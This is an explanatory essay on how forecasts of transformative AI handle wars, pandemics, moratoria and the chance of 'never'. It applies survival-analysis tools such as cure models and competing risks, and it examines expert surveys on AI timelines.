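# Wars, pandemics, moratoria and "never" in forecasts of transformative AI

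## What a timeline forecast says and what it assumes

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Researchers make these forecasts by surveying experts, extrapolating trends in computing power and test scores, and pooling the guesses of people on prediction sites. A forecast can fail because the technology turns out to be harder to develop than expected, or because the work is stopped by an outside event, such as a war that closes the chip factories, a pandemic, a financial collapse, or a legal ban. Some forecasters deliberately exclude such events, and others don't say whether they counted them.

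A full timeline forecast is a curve that gives, for each future date, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the date at which that probability reaches 50%. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, shows how much information is lost when a forecast is reduced to a single year. His example is a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 and has since moved earlier. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this that the milestone could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that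 it falls outside even that range.

The curve's far end, or tail, shows the probability of "never". The curve climbs to 100% if transformative AI is certain to arrive eventually. Otherwise it levels off lower, and the remaining gap is the probability that it never arrives. Published forecasts often stop too early to show which is meant. The biological anchors method, which estimates the cost of training an AI model as big as a human brain, put transformative AI at about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100, according to Cold Takes' *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*. Those figures don't show how much of the other 20% is for arrival after 2100 and how much is for never.

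### The milestones

Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy introduced the term "transformative AI" in a 2016 post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers took the term to mean a smaller change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

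Karnofsky admitted that the rough definition left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed one that AI could meet in any of these ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of its wages.
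- It could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Even so, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compared such definitions, found it far from obvious what it would mean for AI advances to cause change on that scale.

The term "transformative AI" describes effects on the world. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that rival terms such as superintelligence describe what a system can do. Most forecasters prefer to forecast an ability because it is easier to check. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to think about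 feasibility and to ignore adoption.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, uses two other milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company "would rather fire all their human researchers" than do without AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. For modelling purposes, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines TED-AI as a system that could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. TED-AI is probably harder to reach than SAR. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* explains that TED-AI must also overcome every remaining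 weakness relative to people, including in vision, which an AI researcher may not need to do.

The meanings of labels shift, so two forecasts can use the same name for different events. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) applies the name SAR only to a system that does the best human researcher's job 30 times faster, in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. HLMI, in the definition Karnofsky quoted in 2016, meant carrying out most human professions about as well as a typical human, which is much easier than beating people at every task.

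These differences matter for disruption because a stricter test usually gives outside events more chances to interfere. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) sets about the strictest test in use. It requires AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already deployed at scale. Self-driving vehicles that automated every driving job would not be enough. A test that strict probably takes longer to meet, which leaves more years in which a war or a depression could come first. Meeting it also requires building chip factories, power stations and cheap robots, which wars and depressions hit hard. A SAR, by contrast, could in principle appear inside one company's data centers while the rest of the economy looked much as it does now.

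A ban shows the same thing. Suppose governments let laboratories develop very capable AI but ban its widespread use. Transformative AI in the rough sense would not have arrived, because no transformation would follow, but a survey respondent who took the HLMI instruction literally would have to say that HLMI had. Grace and colleagues went further in their questions about individual tasks. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in under a year, and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. Under that wording, the answers cannot reflect a collective decision to refrain.

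The stricter the definition, the more probability "impossible" deserves. If machines could never have some human abilities, HLMI would never arrive. Transformative AI still might, because Karnofsky meant the term to include systems that lack many human abilities.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An airline accurately gives the flight time to a city as three hours. This is a conditional forecast, because it assumes that the plane flies and leaves out the chance that the airline cancels the flight. A passenger who wants to know how long she will be in her seat needs only the flight time. If she has to be at a wedding that evening, she also needs the chance of cancellation. The probability that she reaches the wedding on time, with storms and strikes counted, is an unconditional forecast.

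Many of the best-known AI timelines estimate how long development would take without major interruptions. Grace and colleagues asked for HLMI dates on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that they had not been clear whether their dates described what would actually happen. Their supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the authors were assuming that they did not. They decided that their future forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. By November the group was forecasting SAR for 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

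These conditions exclude different things. The HLMI wording plainly rules out a war that halts research, but it is much less clear whether an orderly treaty against advanced AI would be a "major negative disruption" to science, and each respondent had to decide that alone. The November wording excludes a deliberate slowdown of AI but not other disruptions. A blockade of Taiwan would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI, so on a literal reading the 2027 forecast should already include that risk. The wording alone doesn't show whether the forecasters included it.

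It is reasonable to state a condition, as Lifland and his co-authors do. They think forecasting the technically feasible pace is more informative than guessing how much slowing there will be. The November post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A government weighing that proposal wants to know what happens if it does nothing, and it couldn't learn that from a forecast that already included the chance of a pause.

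Ord, by contrast, lists "Forecasting 'could' instead of 'will'" among 14 common errors in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He is right about people whose plans have to allow for interruptions to AI development. A bigger problem than the choice between the two kinds of forecast is that "2027, if nobody slows down" becomes "2027" when articles quote one another and drop the condition.

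### Delay, prevention and the meanings of "never"

A delay moves the arrival of transformative AI to a later date, while prevention means it never arrives. Ord makes nearly the same distinction between a pause, after which development resumes automatically, and a moratorium, which stays in force until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. A pause is designed to delay arrival, but a moratorium may turn out to delay or prevent it, and for years nobody will be able to tell which.

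Forecasts with a fixed deadline don't distinguish between delay and prevention. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2043, so they lower their estimate to account for a depression that could reduce investment for a few years and delay arrival from 2042 to 2046. That is correct for their question, but the same depression hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether transformative AI will ever exist.

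"Never", too, can mean several things:

1. The technology is impossible. No amount of time, money or peace would produce it. Few forecasters hold this view, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention people who regard general AI as a philosophical impossibility.
2. People forbid it permanently, or give it up. Ord's precedent is human cloning. He argues that what holds cloning back is mainly that most researchers do not want to do it, since nobody monitors every laboratory.
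3. Civilization ends first, or collapses and does not recover far enough to resume the work.
4. The milestone has not arrived by the last date in the question.

The fourth item concerns the question itself, which can group very late arrival with no arrival at all. In December 2025 Kokotajlo put about 6% on there being no artificial general intelligence "even in 2050". That 6% includes worlds where it arrives in 2051 and worlds where it never arrives because it is impossible, permanently banned, or prevented by the collapse of civilization. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI, which he defines more loosely than Karnofsky did, has an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. About a tenth of his probability therefore lies more than a century out, and he does not divide it between very late and never. Such figures give only an upper limit on the probability of never, which for Kokotajlo was about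 6% at the time, though his actual probability might have been close to zero.

Setting a later end date for the question separates the fourth meaning from the others. If the question runs to 2150 instead of 2050, the "not by then" probability falls by the chance that transformative AI arrives between those years. The part that comes from impossibility, permanent bans and extinction stays the same.

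If transformative AI is impossible, it is impossible already, and waiting changes only how confident anyone can be about that. But the longer the technical work takes, the more time there is for a ban or catastrophe to come first. A forecaster with a late median therefore has reason to put more probability on "never" than one who expects arrival in two years.

### Disruptions that AI progress makes more or less likely

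That last argument holds fully only for disruptions unrelated to AI. An earthquake under a chip factory is as likely in a year of rapid AI progress as in a year of none, but the likelihood of other disruptions depends on the progress itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask how likely war and regulation are in a world already on its way to transformative AI, rather than in general, and conclude that such a world runs a higher risk of war and restrictive regulation. To illustrate the risk of war, they ask the reader to imagine being Russia when the United States invents general AI and Russia's export markets, military power and standing are suddenly in doubt. Ord similarly worries that China would have a strong incentive to strike first if the United States neared a technology that could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent.

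The effect can run the other way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect natural pandemics to become less dangerous in a world close to transformative AI, and engineered ones to become more dangerous as biotechnology gets easier to use. Many cases are mixed. China's claim to Taiwan has a history separate from AI, but Taiwan's chip factories now give both sides another reason to care who controls the island.

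The historical record is a fair guide to how often earthquakes and natural pandemics happen, but a poor one to how governments behave when they believe a rival is a year from transformative AI, because no government has yet been in that position. A short timeline doesn't offer much protection from war either. Two years leave little time for an unrelated war to break out, but a war provoked by AI progress would tend to come when progress is fastest, which may be just before transformative AI arrives. If progress stalls, the risk of that kind of war should ease, while the cumulative risk from unrelated wars, pandemics and earthquakes keeps growing each year.

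Readers of any published timeline can ask which wars, pandemics, moratoria or similar events its author left out, whether by a stated condition, by the definition of the milestone, or by not thinking about them. They can also ask how including those events would change the dates and the decisions based on them.

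## The arithmetic of delay, prevention and "never"

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, has formulas that work for AI timelines. Doctors face a similar forecasting problem with cancer patients, whose tumors may return next year, in twenty years, or never, either because the treatment worked or because the patient dies of something else first. An oncologist has data from thousands of patients, but an AI forecaster has only one world, in which the event hasn't happened yet. The examples below therefore use illustrative numbers.

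### A fixed probability of never

The simplest method sets aside a share of probability for "never" and spreads the rest over dates. Call that share π. Let F₀(t) be the forecast for the worlds in which transformative AI does arrive at some point, so that F₀ climbs to 100%. The probability that AI has arrived by time t is then

F(t) = (1 − π) × F₀(t)

Statisticians call this a cure model because in medicine π is the share of patients who are cured. The curve levels off at 1 − π. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to papers by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952.

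Suppose π is 10% and F₀ reaches 50% in 2040. The full forecast is then 45% in 2040, and its median comes later, when F₀ reaches 55.6%, since 90% of 55.6% is 50%. If π is above 50%, the forecast has no median. Researchers often fit gamma curves to survey answers. These curves always rise to 100%, so using one sets π to zero, perhaps unintentionally.

The cured share, π, is hard to estimate because the study must run past the time by which every uncured patient would have relapsed (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*). Before then, a patient who is still healthy may be cured or may relapse later, and the data look the same either way. Short studies often overstate the cured share, according to Silva-Resende and colleagues.

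In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 patients whose risk rose and fell in waves. All of them would eventually have had the event, so the true cured share was zero. When the study ended during a lull, the survival curves flattened out at 55 to 60%, the standard tests indicated both a cured group and enough follow-up, and the fitted model put the cured share at about 55%. When they extended the study to the next lull, the estimate dropped to 25%.

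A lull in AI progress could mislead a forecaster in the same way. No arrivals have been recorded, so forecasters have no curve to fit and must base π on arguments about impossibility, bans and catastrophe.

### Competing risks

Putter and Andersen's larger complaint about cure models is that π doesn't show what happens instead of the event. They reanalyzed records of 1,406 leukemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. Patients over 30 died at a much higher rate before they could relapse, so a cure model made them look, if anything, more likely to be cured of relapse. In an AI forecast, "10% never" likewise doesn't show what happens instead.

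Putter and Andersen prefer to treat death as a competing risk, an event that rules out the event of interest if it happens first. For AI, the competing risks are events that could permanently prevent it, such as a ban that nobody lifts or a collapse without recovery. Each event has a hazard rate, which is its chance of happening per year, given that none of the events has happened yet.

The cumulative incidence is the probability that the event of interest has occurred by time t, allowing for competing events that may happen first. *Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2007) gives the general formula. For each short interval, it multiplies the chance that no event of any kind has happened yet by the hazard of the event of interest over that interval, then adds up the results from the start to t. The hazards can vary over time.

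If they stay constant, the sum has a short formula. Let a be the hazard of arrival and d the hazard of permanent prevention. The chance that neither has happened by time s is e^(−(a+d)s). Multiplying by a and integrating from 0 to t gives

F(t) = a/(a+d) × (1 − e^(−(a+d)t))

*Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* applies this formula to COVID-19 patients, who either die in the hospital or are discharged. As t grows, the second factor approaches 1, so F(t) approaches a/(a+d). *Nonparametric competing risks analysis using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART)* (2018) also gives this limit.

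The limit is easier to see by counting worlds. Start with 1,000 of them, a 10% yearly chance of arrival and a 1% yearly chance of prevention. In the first year about 100 worlds get transformative AI and 10 lose it for good. In the second year the remaining 890 split in the same proportion, 89 to 9. The ratio stays at ten to one every year, so in the end ten worlds out of eleven get AI, or 91%. (The formula lets events fall at any moment, so a 10% hazard works out at a 9.5% chance over a full year. The conversion is 1 − e^(−rate × time), as Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, in *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, note.)

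This fast case contrasts with a slow one, in which prevention still has a hazard of 1% a year but arrival has a hazard of only 2% a year.

| | Fast case (a = 10%) | Slow case (a = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI ever arrives | 91% | 67% |
| Median if nothing could prevent it | 6.9 years | 34.7 years |
| Median with prevention counted | 7.3 years | 46.2 years |
| Median among worlds where it arrives | 6.3 years | 23.1 years |

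The same 1% annual chance of prevention barely changes the fast forecast, but it makes the slow forecast's median more than eleven years later, and in a third of cases transformative AI never arrives. The slow forecast changes more because it leaves more time for prevention to happen. The average wait until either arrival or prevention is 1/(a+d), which is about 9 years in the fast case and 33 in the slow one. At 1% a year, those waits give a 9% and a 33% chance of prevention.

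Short timelines leave less time for disruption even without the odd assumption that AI is as likely to arrive this year as in any later year. If the technical work instead takes a known number of years and faces the same 1% risk of disruption each year, AI has a 93% chance of arriving if the work takes 7 years and a 70% chance if it takes 35.

The conclusion depends on d staying the same when a changes. If rapid progress tripled the risk of a preventing event, to 3% a year, the probability of eventual arrival in the fast case would fall from 91% to 77%. If d rose in proportion to a, speed would make no difference to that probability, because a/(a+d) depends only on the ratio of a to d.

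### Three medians for one forecast

Three people who agreed on every number in the slow case could correctly report medians of 23, 35 and 46 years. The 35-year median assumes that nothing prevents AI. The 46-year median is unconditional. The 23-year median covers only the worlds in which AI arrives, and it is the lowest because prevention mostly removes late arrivals. There is little time for anything to prevent AI that would have arrived in year 5, but AI that would have arrived in year 80 has probably been prevented before then.

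A reader who assumes that the first two figures measure the same thing will mistake the eleven-year gap between them for a disagreement about technology. The 23-year figure may be more misleading. It can come from asking "if transformative AI ever arrives, when will it be?", and the correct answer to that question gets earlier as the risk of catastrophe rises, even though the question sounds like one about technical difficulty.

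Mixing up the curves also gives a wrong answer when a forecaster adds "never" to an existing timeline. Suppose she starts with the technical forecast, whose median is 34.7 years, decides there is a one in three chance of never, and multiplies the whole curve by two thirds. Her new median is 69 years, but the correct figure is 46. The cure model requires F₀ to be the forecast for worlds where AI does arrive, which in the slow case has a median of 23 years. Scaling the technical curve instead discounts an arrival in year 2 as heavily as one in year 80. That is fine when π is the probability that AI is impossible, since the impossibility would apply from the first day. For risks that build up over time, she should use the competing-risks formula.

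### Delays

Most disruptions would delay AI rather than prevent it. Suppose there is a 3% yearly chance of a disruption that stops work for five years, after which work resumes where it left off. Count only the first such disruption. It delays AI by five years if it comes before AI, and has no effect if AI comes first. The chance that the disruption comes first, calculated as before, is 3/(3+10), or 23%, in the fast case and 3/(3+2), or 60%, in the slow case. Multiplying each chance by five years gives an average delay of about 1.2 years in the fast case and 3 years in the slow case.

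In the fast case, 77% of worlds have no delay and 23% have a five-year delay. The average of 1.2 years is a poor guide for planning because no world has that delay. A government that wants to know how likely AI is within a decade needs the probability of each delay.

Counting only the first disruption makes little difference in the fast case, where a second is unlikely, but it matters a good deal in the slow one. If disruptions can recur once work has resumed, their expected number before arrival is 3%/a, or 0.3 in the fast case and 1.5 in the slow one. The average delays rise to 1.5 and 7.5 years. Both are 15% of the undisturbed average wait, which is 10 years in the fast case and 50 in the slow one. When repeats are counted, this kind of disruption lengthens every timeline by the same proportion.

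A delay also raises the chance that transformative AI is never built. During a five-year stoppage, something could still end the work permanently, and at a risk of 1% a year, the chance of that is nearly 5%. A forecaster who models wars only as delays should add this risk to the probability of "never".

### How waiting changes the probability of never

Suppose a forecaster gives "never" 10% today and AI then fails to appear for years. By Bayes' rule, the probability of never becomes

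π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − F₀(t)))

As time passes without AI, the probability of "never" rises slowly at first and then quickly. If 10 of 100 worlds will never have AI, then when half of F₀ has passed, AI has arrived in 45 of the other 90. Of the 55 worlds still without it, 10 are "never" worlds, so the probability of "never" has risen from 10% to 18%. When nine tenths of F₀ has passed, only 19 worlds are without AI, including the same 10, and the probability is 53%.

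Cancer researchers use the same quantity to decide when to call a patient cured. In *A new approach to estimate time-to-cure from cancer registries data*, Boussari, Romain and colleagues (2018) set the threshold at a 95% probability of cure. By that standard, a forecaster who initially gave "never" a 10% probability could not conclude that transformative AI will never arrive until F₀ reached 99.4%.

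The chance of ever succeeding can fall while the chance of succeeding soon rises. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) gives the example of a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped to 33%, but the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%, because only one drawer is left.

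*An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a question on the LessWrong forum, asks when the estimated chance of AI should begin to fall if AI keeps not arriving. Someone who thinks AI is fairly likely within ten years will presumably think it even more likely a decade later. A reply identified this as a hope function problem. The answer depends on the shape of F₀. If π is 10% and F₀ is spread evenly over 50 years, like the drawers, the chance of arrival within the next ten years starts at 18%, then rises to 28% after twenty years without AI and 64% after forty. Over the same forty years, the chance that AI ever arrives falls from 90% to 64%. Both drop to zero at year 50. If F₀ instead has a constant 10% hazard, the ten-year chance starts at 57% and falls from the first day, to 49% after ten years and 35% after twenty.

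All of this applies to the kind of "never" that is already settled but hidden, as it would be if transformative AI were impossible. But people would notice a permanent ban or a collapse of civilization. If ten years pass with neither AI nor a ban, the constant-hazard model gives the same 9% chance of never as at the start, because both hazards are unchanged.

In practice nobody knows the hazards, and waiting does provide evidence about them. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast and slow cases equal weight. Her initial probability of never is 21%, halfway between 9% in the fast case and 33% in the slow case. After twenty years with neither AI nor prevention, her weight on the fast case has fallen to about 17%, and her probability of never has risen to 29%.

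### Treating prevented cases as unfinished

Researchers usually draw survival curves from medical records with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It assumes that patients who leave a study before having the event being studied go on to have it at the same rate as those who remain. This is reasonable for a patient who was still healthy when the study ended, but wrong for one who died of something else, because she can no longer have the event.

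The mistake can be large. Sørensen and colleagues estimated the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death in 156,245 Danish patients after a first blood clot in a vein. The estimate was 30.7% when they treated other deaths as departures from the study, and 23.5% when they counted those deaths as competing events. Putter and colleagues studied whether AIDS or a more dangerous form of the virus came first in 329 men with HIV. After 13 years, the Kaplan–Meier estimates were 57% for AIDS first and 50% for the more dangerous form first, which add up to more than 100% even though only one can come first. The correct figures were 41% and 38%.

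In the slow AI case, calculating each risk separately again gives a total above 100%. Over 50 years, a 2% annual hazard gives a 63% chance of arrival, and a 1% annual hazard gives a 39% chance of prevention. The competing-risks formula gives a 52% chance of arrival, a 26% chance of prevention and a 22% chance that neither has happened. The error is much smaller in the fast case, where ignoring prevention gives a 63% chance of arrival over ten years instead of 61%. *Influence of Competing Risks on Estimates of Recurrence Risk*, a study of breast cancer analyses, also recommends using cumulative incidence, especially for long follow-up.

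A forecaster could make this mistake by simulating a thousand futures, dropping any run from the count once a war or ban permanently ends the work, and using the remaining runs to represent those she dropped. She could also make it by studying how long past technologies took to arrive and treating abandoned projects as if they were still in progress.

If the two hazards are independent, 63% is the probability of arrival in a world where prevention cannot happen. The figure is therefore useful as a conditional forecast, but it is wrong to present it as a forecast for the actual world.

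### Linked disruptions

That condition is doubtful. The study of competing risks dates to the 18th century, when Bernoulli tried to work out how much mortality would fall if smallpox disappeared. To do that, he needed to know whether the people spared by smallpox would then die of other causes at the ordinary rate. Putter and colleagues think such assumptions may suit machine parts but will rarely be true of people. The same problem affects AI forecasts. Rivalry between the United States and China may speed up AI development while raising the risk of war, so ending the rivalry to prevent war might also slow AI.

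No amount of data on which event came first can show whether the risks are independent, because for any set of linked risks there is a set of independent ones that would produce identical records. Putter and colleagues credit this result to Cox and Tsiatis. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the independence assumption "untestable and unjustifiable". An unconditional forecast doesn't need the assumption, because the cumulative incidence formula uses each hazard as it is in the actual world, including the effects of any links. Forecasters have to guess how the other hazards would change only if they want to know what would happen with a risk removed.

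The assumption of independence causes more trouble when forecasters estimate the chance of avoiding each disruption separately and multiply the results. With five disruptions that each have a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all five is 59% if they are independent, 90% if they would happen only together, as results of one war over Taiwan, and 50% if no two could happen together. This matters for any estimate that multiplies many probabilities, such as the ten-factor one by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

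The remedy is to ask for each probability given that the earlier events on the list haven't happened. If war and a severe chip shortage each have a 10% chance, and four out of five such shortages would come from a war, the chance of a shortage without a war is 2%. The chance of escaping both is then 88%, whereas multiplying the two 90% chances of escape would give 81%. Overlapping delays shouldn't be added together either. If a war halts AI work for five years and causes a chip shortage over the same five years, the total delay is five years.

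### Shocks already in the trend

A forecaster who extrapolates from past progress has usually already accounted for some disruption. Suppose a pandemic delayed progress by one year during the last ten, and transformative AI is ten years away at the average pace of that decade. Without further disruption, it would take nine years. If she expects another pandemic to cause a one-year delay, she should forecast ten years, which is what the trend already implies. Adding another year for pandemics would count them twice and give eleven.

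She can avoid this by listing the shocks that occurred in the period her trend line is fitted to. She can then either leave those kinds of shock out of her adjustment or remove their effect from the trend before adding a new estimate. Leaving them out works only if future shocks are similar in size and frequency to the past ones. Ten years of data with one moderate pandemic don't include the effect of a war that closes the chip factories, so she still has to add that.

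## How expert surveys and forecasting platforms handle disruption and "never"

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the questions have stayed almost identical, so a shift in the answers should reflect a change of opinion. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

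Some respondents forecast HLMI. Others forecast full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues report these dates for a 50% chance of each:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. Opinion has moved in the three years since, but how AI Impacts asked the questions and processed the answers still matters to anyone who quotes the results.

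The 69-year gap between the two 2023 medians is odd, because a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job. One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues mention that researchers may expect such a disruption, which would push only their full-automation dates later.

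The raw answers make it hard to believe that disruption explains the difference between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the averages from the half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates. The average probability of HLMI was 18% within ten years and 35% within twenty, compared with 6% and 12% for full automation. For disruption to explain this, respondents would have to expect it to block two thirds of arrivals in the first ten years and have almost no further effect in the next ten, because the missing share is still about two thirds after twenty years. The risk of wars and pandemics builds up over time, so it doesn't fit this pattern.

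A likelier cause is the order of the questions. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or answered about adoption despite being told not to.

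The HLMI date, which assumes no disruption, is reported more often than the other. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplied three points on a curve. Half of them gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave its probability in 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. A gamma curve has a shape k and a scale θ, and the probability of arrival by time t is

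F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Γ(k) is the same integral taken to infinity, so F(t) approaches 1 as t grows, whatever k and θ are. Any average of such curves also approaches 1.

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI an 11% chance of arriving within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 36% within 40. She may believe that the probability will level off at 50% because HLMI could turn out to be impossible. A gamma curve fits her three answers almost perfectly, but it climbs to about two thirds after a century and nearly 90% after two. Her answers don't contradict the curve because the survey didn't ask her about the far future.

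Respondents who gave years could express "never", though not in an obvious way. The form for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had blank boxes for numbers of years and no "never" option. In 2023 a few people typed "never" or "infinity" anyway, and Grace and colleagues replaced those entries with 100,000,000 years. They report that the choice of number did not affect the analysis.

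For example, suppose someone enters 20 years for a 10% chance, 60 years for 50%, and "never" for 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve passes exactly through the first two points, then reaches 90% after about 135 years and 99% after about 230. At 100 million years it is at 100%, ten points above her 90%, and the gap would be the same at a billion years, so her "never" has no effect on the curve.

A person who enters "never" for both 50% and 90% has much more influence. The best-fitting curve then takes millions of years to reach 100% and is still below 20% after a thousand. In practice, the method keeps the views of firm skeptics but discards those of people who think there is a 10 to 50% chance that HLMI never comes.

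Adamczewski noticed the same fault in the real data. When a gamma curve can't match all three points, the fitting method tends to match two and ignore the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted the data with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and to his surprise the combined forecast barely changed.

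This is reassuring about the medians but not about "never". All the curves he tried are probability distributions over dates, so they all rise to 100%, which rules out "never". He did not try a curve with a ceiling below 100%, as in a cure model, and the ceiling would be hard to estimate from three answers that stop at 40 or 50 years.

Other choices change the results much more. In 2023 the median wait for HLMI was 17 years among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities and 34 among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the change in the combined HLMI date between any two of the surveys.

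The method of averaging also affects how much "never" answers count. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents are sure that AI will arrive by 2100 and 20 are sure that it never will. The mean of their curves levels off at 80%, while the median curve reaches 100%, as if the skeptics had not replied. AI Impacts used the mean, and its probability of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents gave it almost no chance for centuries. Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and full-automation answers and took medians, which gave 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and it is clearly worse for a forecaster who wants to know how much doubt there is that AI will ever arrive.

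### Surveys that offered "never" as an answer

Surveys before those by AI Impacts also told respondents to assume no disruption. In a 2011 conference survey, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". When Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they instead used the broader wording about scientific activity. AI Impacts modeled its HLMI question on theirs.

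Müller and Bostrom also gave respondents a box marked "never", which the later AI Impacts form lacked. Of their 170 respondents, 2 ticked it for the date at which HLMI would be 10% likely, 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Ticking "never" for the 90% date means giving HLMI less than a 90% chance of ever existing, not predicting that it will never exist.

On this reading of the ticks, roughly 84% of respondents put the probability that HLMI is never built at 10% or less, 12% put it between 10% and 50%, and 4% put it above 50%. The average must be between 4% and 18%. Since the question had already excluded major disruptions, that range mostly reflects doubts about whether HLMI is possible and whether people would persist in building it. A forecaster has to add the chance of a permanent collapse separately.

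Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects their median of 2040 for a 50% chance, but it has more effect on their median of 2075 for a 90% chance. Counting the 28 "never" answers to the 90% question as later than any year would move that median to about the 60th percentile of the named years.

Offering a "never" box seems to have made a large difference. In Adamczewski's tables, the 2023 respondents' average wait for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years, though the median is 50. Entries of 100,000,000 years almost certainly account for that average, in which case only about one respondent in 200 typed "never". In Müller and Bostrom's poll, one in six ticked the "never" box, even though their definition of HLMI was easier to meet, requiring only that machines do most professions as well as a typical person.

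Müller and Bostrom's group also included people from a philosophy conference who were often critical of bold claims about AI, and ten years of AI progress separated the polls. These differences alone are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap. Most people who doubt that HLMI will ever be 90% likely probably write "100" or "500" in a field for a number of years. The scarcity of "never" in the AI Impacts data is therefore weak evidence that researchers consider HLMI inevitable.

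Including "never" as a survey answer doesn't reliably show how many people believe it. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop where AI research began, 123 participants chose the earliest time at which machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". "Never" and "more than 50 years" each got 41%. On the same day, only 14% said "never" about understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, nearly 18% of respondents agreed that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, yet only 1% answered "never" when asked for the date by which HLMI would have a 10% chance of existing. These answers conflict, because HLMI should have no chance at all if no method can contribute to it.

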